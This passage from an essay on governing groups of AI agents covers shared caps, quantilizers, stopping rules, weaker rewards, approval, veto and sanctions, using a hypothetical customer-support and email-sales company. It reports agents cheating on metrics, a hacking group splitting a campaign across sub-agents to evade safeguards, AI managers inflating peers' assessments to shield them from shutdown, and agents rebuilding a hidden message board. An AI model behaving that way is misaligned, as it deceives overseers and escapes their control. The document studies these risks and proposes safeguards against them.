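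The company should also count tickets instead of votes. Hossain and colleagues found that treating every vote as separate evidence made one system look significantly better than another in up to 28% of comparisons where a test based on whole items found no significant difference. Label errors can also mislead the company, because it compares every evaluator with the same label, and a wrong label looks like a mistake all the evaluators share. Afrin and Shihab show that a second label with independent errors can correct for this.

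As the metric rises, the company should keep adding tickets to the set from the agents with the highest totals. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary data, but disagreed more after training had changed the answers. Similarly, a panel that passed the check when agents closed 10 tickets a day may fail it when they close 25.

Other kinds of diversity need different checks. To check diversity of information, the company can give one agent evidence that customers' problems are going unsolved and see whether the group changes what it does. For methods, it should count the distinct ways agents close tickets, since 30 agents may use only a few. For objectives, it can run the group with and without the new targets, using the same compute. If the agents close just as many tickets either way, the new targets aren't slowing them, and their messages may show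 whether they have made a deal.

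## How to set limits and stopping rules for a whole group

Good evaluators can catch exploits, but a group can also overshoot by doing too much honest work, so someone has to limit or stop the work. A limit on each agent is enough when the harm comes from what a single agent does. In the support example, agents leave problems unsolved because they rush, so a cap of 20 tickets a day for each agent keeps them all within the valid range, however many agents there are.

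A cap on each agent doesn't work when the harm depends on the total. Suppose the company also has 25 agents that email offers to customers. More emails bring more sales until the total reaches 500 a day, when customers start to block the company. A cap of 20 emails a day per agent keeps the total to 500. But if the company adds five agents, the total rises to 600 even though every agent obeys its cap. If ten of the original 25 have nothing to send, the others stop at 300 and the company loses sales.

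Checks on individual agents have the same weakness. Anderson describes a hacking group that got around safeguards by dividing a cyber campaign among several sub-agents. He concludes that safety properties often don't carry over from individual agents to groups.

### A shared counter with a margin for delay

The company can instead count all the emails together and tell every agent to stop when the total reaches 500. This works only if the total is up to date. If each agent sends one email a round and the counter updates every four rounds, the group sends 100 emails between updates. A reading of 499 tells the agents to continue, and the next reading is 599. In general, the group can pass the limit by up to

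number of agents × speed of each agent × delay.

To stay within the limit, the company has to subtract this amount from it and stop the group when the counter reads 400. The final total will then be between 400 and 499, so the company gives up about 50 emails a day on average. Updating the counter every round would reduce the margin to 25. The margin also has to grow with the group. If the agents find a method that doubles their speed, a margin of 100 has to become 200.

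Permits avoid this problem. If the mail server rejects any email without a permit and issues only 500 permits a day, the group can't overshoot, even if the readings are late. But some agents will hold permits they don't use while others wait. The server should also do the counting, since agents rewarded for sales have a reason to report fewer emails than they send.

The company needs a second margin when nobody knows exactly where the limit is, and the size of that margin depends on how much damage an overshoot would do. Suppose the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 400 and 600. In Manheim's gentler model, where the goal falls beyond the limit as slowly as it rose, the best total to aim for is 500, the middle of the range. In his threshold model, where the goal changes sign at the limit, the expected result is best at 400 and falls to zero at 500. The company should aim for its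 best estimate of the limit when a small overshoot does little damage, and for the lowest plausible limit when it could be disastrous. *Take Goodhart Seriously* takes the second approach to general-purpose AI because it treats the loss of control beyond the limit as irreversible.

### Picking a good option instead of the best one

A counter limits how much agents do but not which methods they choose. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the quantilizer, which does limit that choice. It starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, and ranks them by expected score. It then picks at random from the top fraction *q*.

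With *q* = 0.1, the top tenth of actions share all of the probability, so each becomes ten times as likely. An action that an ordinary person would take once in 1,000 times has at most a 1 in 100 chance, whereas an agent that always took the highest-scoring action might take it every time. Since no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely, expected harm is at most 1/*q* times what it would be under ordinary behaviour, even if the metric is badly wrong. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives this bound as 10 times for the top 10% of actions and 100 times for the top 1%.

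The bound is much weaker for a group. If five agents choose independently with *q* = 0.1, any particular combination of their actions can become 10⁵ = 100,000 times as likely. Suppose customers revolt only if all five agents send an aggressive offer on the same day. If each ordinarily sends one on 5% of days, the chance of a revolt on a given day is about 1 in 3.2 million. If the aggressive offer is in the top tenth of options, each quantilizer chooses it half the time, and the chance rises to 1 in 32.

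This multiplication matters only when the harm depends on the combination of aggressive offers. If each offer did separate damage, the total expected harm would rise at most tenfold, as it does for one agent.

To keep the joint factor at 10, each of *n* agents needs *q* = 10^(−1/*n*), which is about 0.63 for five agents and 0.91 for 25. At 0.91, each agent does little more than avoid its worst options. The group can score higher on the metric with the same harm bound of 10 if it ranks whole plans, each with one action per agent, and picks at random from the top 10%. The table assumes that the actions' scores are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

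| Agents | *q* for each agent | Expected total score, choosing separately | Expected total score, choosing one joint plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 25 | 0.91 | 4.4 | 8.8 |

Twenty-five agents that choose a plan together therefore score twice as high as 25 that choose separately, with the same bound on harm. Rivals would find it hard to choose together because they would have to trust one another with their plans.

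Repeated choices weaken the bound just as additional agents do. One agent that quantilizes five times in a row can also make a harmful sequence 100,000 times as likely. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

The method also needs a safe set of ordinary actions. Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution of actions would come from and how anyone would choose the acceptable risk. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a reason to think that unskilled behaviour is often safe. Getting a change accepted into an energy grid's software takes considerable skill, so a program acting at random would be unlikely to manage even that, let alone cause serious harm. But actions that are ordinary for one agent may not be safe when 25 agents take them. If a typical salesperson sends 30 emails a day, 25 agents doing the same will send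 750. The distribution should therefore describe what a whole team of people would do.

A related method penalises an agent for moving away from ordinary behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that the improvement in the true reward is at least as large as the metric's reward minus such a penalty, up to a constant factor. An agent that maximises this difference can't get less true reward than ordinary behaviour does. The paper also constructs a case where a better way of acting exists but the guaranteed improvement can't rise above zero, so someone who insisted on the guarantee would miss it.

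### Stopping before the goal falls

Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that doesn't require measuring the goal during training. It uses an estimate of the largest possible angle, θ, between the metric's reward and the true reward. When the angle is zero, the two rewards rank every way of behaving in the same order.

Early in training, a small change in the agent's behaviour raises the metric a lot. Once the agent has used up the easy improvements, each gain takes a larger change, and the true reward is more likely to fall. The stopping rule assumes that the angle between the metric and the true reward is at most θ. It stops training when the metric rises at less than sin θ times its fastest possible rate per unit of change in behaviour. If θ is 30 degrees, that is half the fastest rate, and if θ is 10 degrees, it is about a sixth. Until then, no true reward within that angle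 of the metric could have fallen.

The rule prevented a fall in the true reward in every simulated world where Karwowski and colleagues tried it. But stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of the world. In most of the experiments the true reward wouldn't have fallen anyway, so the rule often stopped training unnecessarily. Overestimating θ makes the rule stop sooner than it needs to, and underestimating it can remove the protection altogether.

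Each experiment had only one agent. For a group, θ and the change in behaviour would have to describe all the agents together, because a group can change a great deal while each member changes only slightly. People would probably estimate θ from ordinary work, and a large group is more likely to find an exploit that makes the estimate too small.

Measuring the goal directly makes it easier to tell when to stop. In a simple calculation from *Critical-State RL* (2026), the metric keeps rising while the true reward peaks at 0.565 after 10 steps and falls to 0.449 by step 60.

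A rule based on noisy readings of the true reward stopped at step 9 on average and kept 0.560. A rule to stop once the metric no longer improved took effect at step 19 and kept 0.547. Even a crude rule avoided most of the loss. But the position of the peak depends on how quickly harm builds up. In the same example, increasing that rate more than fivefold moved the peak from step 22 to step 2, so someone who didn't know the rate couldn't have chosen a good stopping point in advance.

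*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared stopping rules in a simulation of a cloud platform that trains language models. A held-out score peaked and then fell in 60% of the runs that used human feedback, and kept improving in the other 40%.

| Rule | Harmful runs caught | Healthy runs stopped by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after two falls in a row in the held-out score | 99.3% | 1.5% |
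| Stop every run halfway through | 100% | 64.5% |
| Stop when the training error levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |

Zhang and colleagues designed the harmful runs to decline after a peak, so real runs may be less orderly. Checking after every 5% of a run saved 24% of the planned computing time, while checking after every 30% saved less than 1%. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), training on human preferences can start to do harm before a model has gone through its data once, so the first check should come early.

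Waiting for two falls in a row protects against noise but adds delay. If the email agents get a sales reading every four rounds, and sales fall as fast as they rose, the group will send another 150 to 250 emails after the peak before the rule stops it. The company can't undo those emails the way a training run can go back to its best saved version.

The delay is even longer for the support agents, because the company phones customers a week after their tickets close. If each agent raises its daily total by one ticket every day, it will be closing 27 a day when the company learns the results from the day it closed 20, and solving 8.8 problems a day instead of 10. If the agents added one ticket a week, they would reach only 21 and solve almost as many problems as at 20, but they would take months to get there. As a compromise, they could raise their totals quickly within the range the company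 has already tested and slowly beyond it.

The company may also be able to predict the peak. *Better Call Reward* (2026) proposes tracking the correlation between the metric and the true reward over recent results, which should be near 1 when the metric is working and drift towards zero or below when it isn't. With precise measurements, though, this correlation stays high until the recent results include the peak. The number of extra problems solved per extra ticket gives an earlier warning. In the support example, it falls from 0.5 at 10 tickets to 0.25 at 15, so if it keeps falling at the same rate, it will reach zero at 20, which is the peak. This method would not predict a sudden change of regime, because no such trend would precede it.

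### Weaker rewards for the metric

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied workers who divide their effort among several tasks when their employer can measure only some of them. A larger bonus for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. If workers on a fixed wage would willingly do some of everything, and the unmeasured work matters enough, the employer does best to pay no bonus. Without a bonus, though, people may put less effort into the measured work.

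Cooperating agents need a weaker reward than separate agents to stop at the same total. In the earlier example of five sales agents, each receives the team's total and bears the cost of its own effort. If each instead receives *b* for every unit of the total, separate agents produce 5*b* and cooperating agents produce 25*b*. To stop at a limit of 10, the separate agents need a reward of 2 per unit and the cooperating agents need 0.4. An organisation that gets separate agents to cooperate should therefore cut the reward to a fifth to keep the same total. A cooperating group of ten would need a reward of only 0.1, because its total grows with the square of the group's size.

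Weakening a reward has no effect on an agent that optimises nothing else, because the same behaviour still earns the most. The reward has to be weak compared with something else the agent optimises, such as a penalty for computing time or unusual behaviour. A reward that stops rising at the limit is more reliable, because agents gain nothing by going further.

The timing and form of a reward matter too. Kumari's *Can AI agents police each other?* (2026) reports that in the DeepMind case, the race to claim problems first added to the pressure to cheat. If the support company gives credit for a ticket only after the customer confirms the fix, an agent earns nothing by closing it falsely. But honest agents will also wait a week for their credit, and the confirmations become a metric that agents may try to manipulate.

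### Approval, veto and sanctions

A person can't approve everything a large group does. If 25 agents each submit 10 changes a day and each review takes three minutes, the reviews take 12.5 hours a day. Approving methods is more practical than approving individual actions. The company could let agents use approved methods freely and require a person's approval before a new one enters the shared record. A person would then review any exploit before it could spread through the record, and most of the work would continue without delay.

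Giving every agent a veto creates a different problem. Suppose each of 25 agents independently notices a harmful change 10% of the time and wrongly objects to a good one 2% of the time.

| Objections needed to pause a change | Harmful changes paused | Good changes paused |
|---|---|---|
| One | 93% | 40% |
| Two | 73% | 9% |

Requiring two objections instead of one makes false alarms much rarer but misses more harmful changes. A group of copies of one model would miss even more, since copies tend to overlook the same things. In the DeepMind case, 24 agents objected, so either rule would probably have paused the work if the objectors had been able to trigger it.

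According to Kumari, they proposed sensible repairs, such as checking in an isolated environment that each proof established the statement it was meant to prove, but had no power to make them. Their audits were therefore useful only to someone who could act on the findings.

Penalties also have to be large enough to deter cheating. If audits catch one exploit in ten and cancel its credit, cheating still earns credit on average unless the additional penalty is more than nine times the credit. Graduated sanctions start with a small penalty and increase it for repeated offences, so honest mistakes are punished lightly, but they can be too slow for AI agents. DeepMind's cheaters finished in less than half an hour, so a person who spent that time issuing warnings would have been too late. An automatic pause can stop the work while people decide on the sanction.

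Auditors may also protect one another. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested seven leading AI models and found that an AI manager may inflate another agent's assessment if a poor one could get that agent shut down (Fortune, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026). It may therefore be better for an audit to cancel the credit or pause the method than to threaten the agent.

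The DeepMind researchers recommend graduated sanctions and collective-choice rules, which give the agents a say in the rules they work under. Both are among the conditions that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom identified in 1990 in communities that had managed fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems for generations. She also found clear boundaries on who may use the resource, rules that suit local circumstances, monitoring by people accountable to the users, cheap ways to settle disputes, and outside authorities that respect the users' right to organise. In large systems, she found smaller groups governing themselves within larger ones. DeepMind's agents had clear membership and many volunteer monitors, but no way to change the rules, settle disputes or punish anyone.

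Ostrom's communities also had a strong reason to protect the resource, because they would need it next year. Agents rewarded for a metric may have no such stake in the goal. A price-fixing cartel can use clear membership, monitoring and graduated sanctions to keep prices high. Self-governance makes a group better at pursuing whatever its members want, so the company should give agents the power to govern themselves only if they lose something when the group falls short of the goal.

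### When a cooperating group can stop itself

If agents do have a stake in the goal, cooperation can make them stop sooner. Suppose five agents have reached the limit, and each can earn 3 by pushing one unit further. That unit also does *d* of damage to each of the five agents. An agent that considers only itself will continue as long as *d* is less than 3. A cooperating group counts the damage to all five members, so it stops once 5*d* exceeds 3, or *d* exceeds 0.6.

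With *d* = 1, an agent that continues alone gains 2, but if all five continue, each loses 2. Rivals will continue even if they all foresee this loss, while a cooperating group will agree to stop. If *d* is below 0.6, both the rivals and the cooperating group will continue, because most of the damage falls on somebody else.

The agents can stop together only if someone can see whether they have met the goal, but the agents themselves must not see the held-out measure. The company can therefore show the results to a person outside the group, who tells the agents only whether to continue.

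The agents also need to trust that the others will stop. A shared counter helps because everyone can see whether the total is still rising. A way to make agreements helps too, and the Gemini strategies in Willis and colleagues' shared-resource game lacked one.

Finally, someone must have the authority to stop every agent in the group. Kumari describes one DeepMind agent that stopped working until the system was trustworthy again, and another that filed a report and left. Neither could stop the cheaters, so each only withdrew its own honest work. If agents in the group push in opposite directions, the stop should apply to all of them at once, because stopping only one side would let the metric jump.

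The case for this stopping rule is mostly theoretical, because neither DeepMind's agents nor those of Willis and colleagues could stop together. A better test would give a cooperating group a stake in the goal, a reliable warning and a working stop button, then compare it with competing agents given the same warning.

### Keeping official channels open

If a group's forum is closed to stop an exploit from spreading, agents may move to channels that nobody monitors. The DeepMind researchers warn of this and recommend official channels that are attractive to agents and easy to audit, according to The Indian Express. Their experiment kept the channels open, so it didn't test what happens when they close. There is better evidence from OpenAI, whose agents set up their hidden message board again after the company unknowingly cleared it.

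The company can leave the forum open but hold each new method for a day while someone checks it. The wait delays legitimate methods as well as bad ones, and agents might still share a method in private messages. But if the wait is short and predictable, they have less reason to set up their own channel.

### Which measures to apply first

The company should start with measures that work even if the agents don't cooperate with them, and add the others as it learns more about the group:

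1. Before the agents start, name a person who can stop all of them, and test that the stop works.
2. Put a hard cap on the total in the system the agents have to use, such as the mail server. Set it below the lowest plausible limit if an overshoot could be disastrous.
3. Measure the goal often enough that the group can't do serious damage between readings, or slow the group down until this is true. Stop after two falls in a row, or after one if the damage would be hard to undo.
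4. Make the reward level off at the limit, and delay credit until someone has checked the result.
5. Require approval for new methods, and let two objections pause one.
6. Give agents the power to impose sanctions only after tests show that they use it to protect the goal.

Quantilizers are worth using alongside the cap when the company has good records of how a whole human team behaves and the agents make few decisions in a row. If the group stays within the valid range and the held-out measure is still rising, the company can raise the cap by less than the remaining margin and wait for a full set of results before raising it again.
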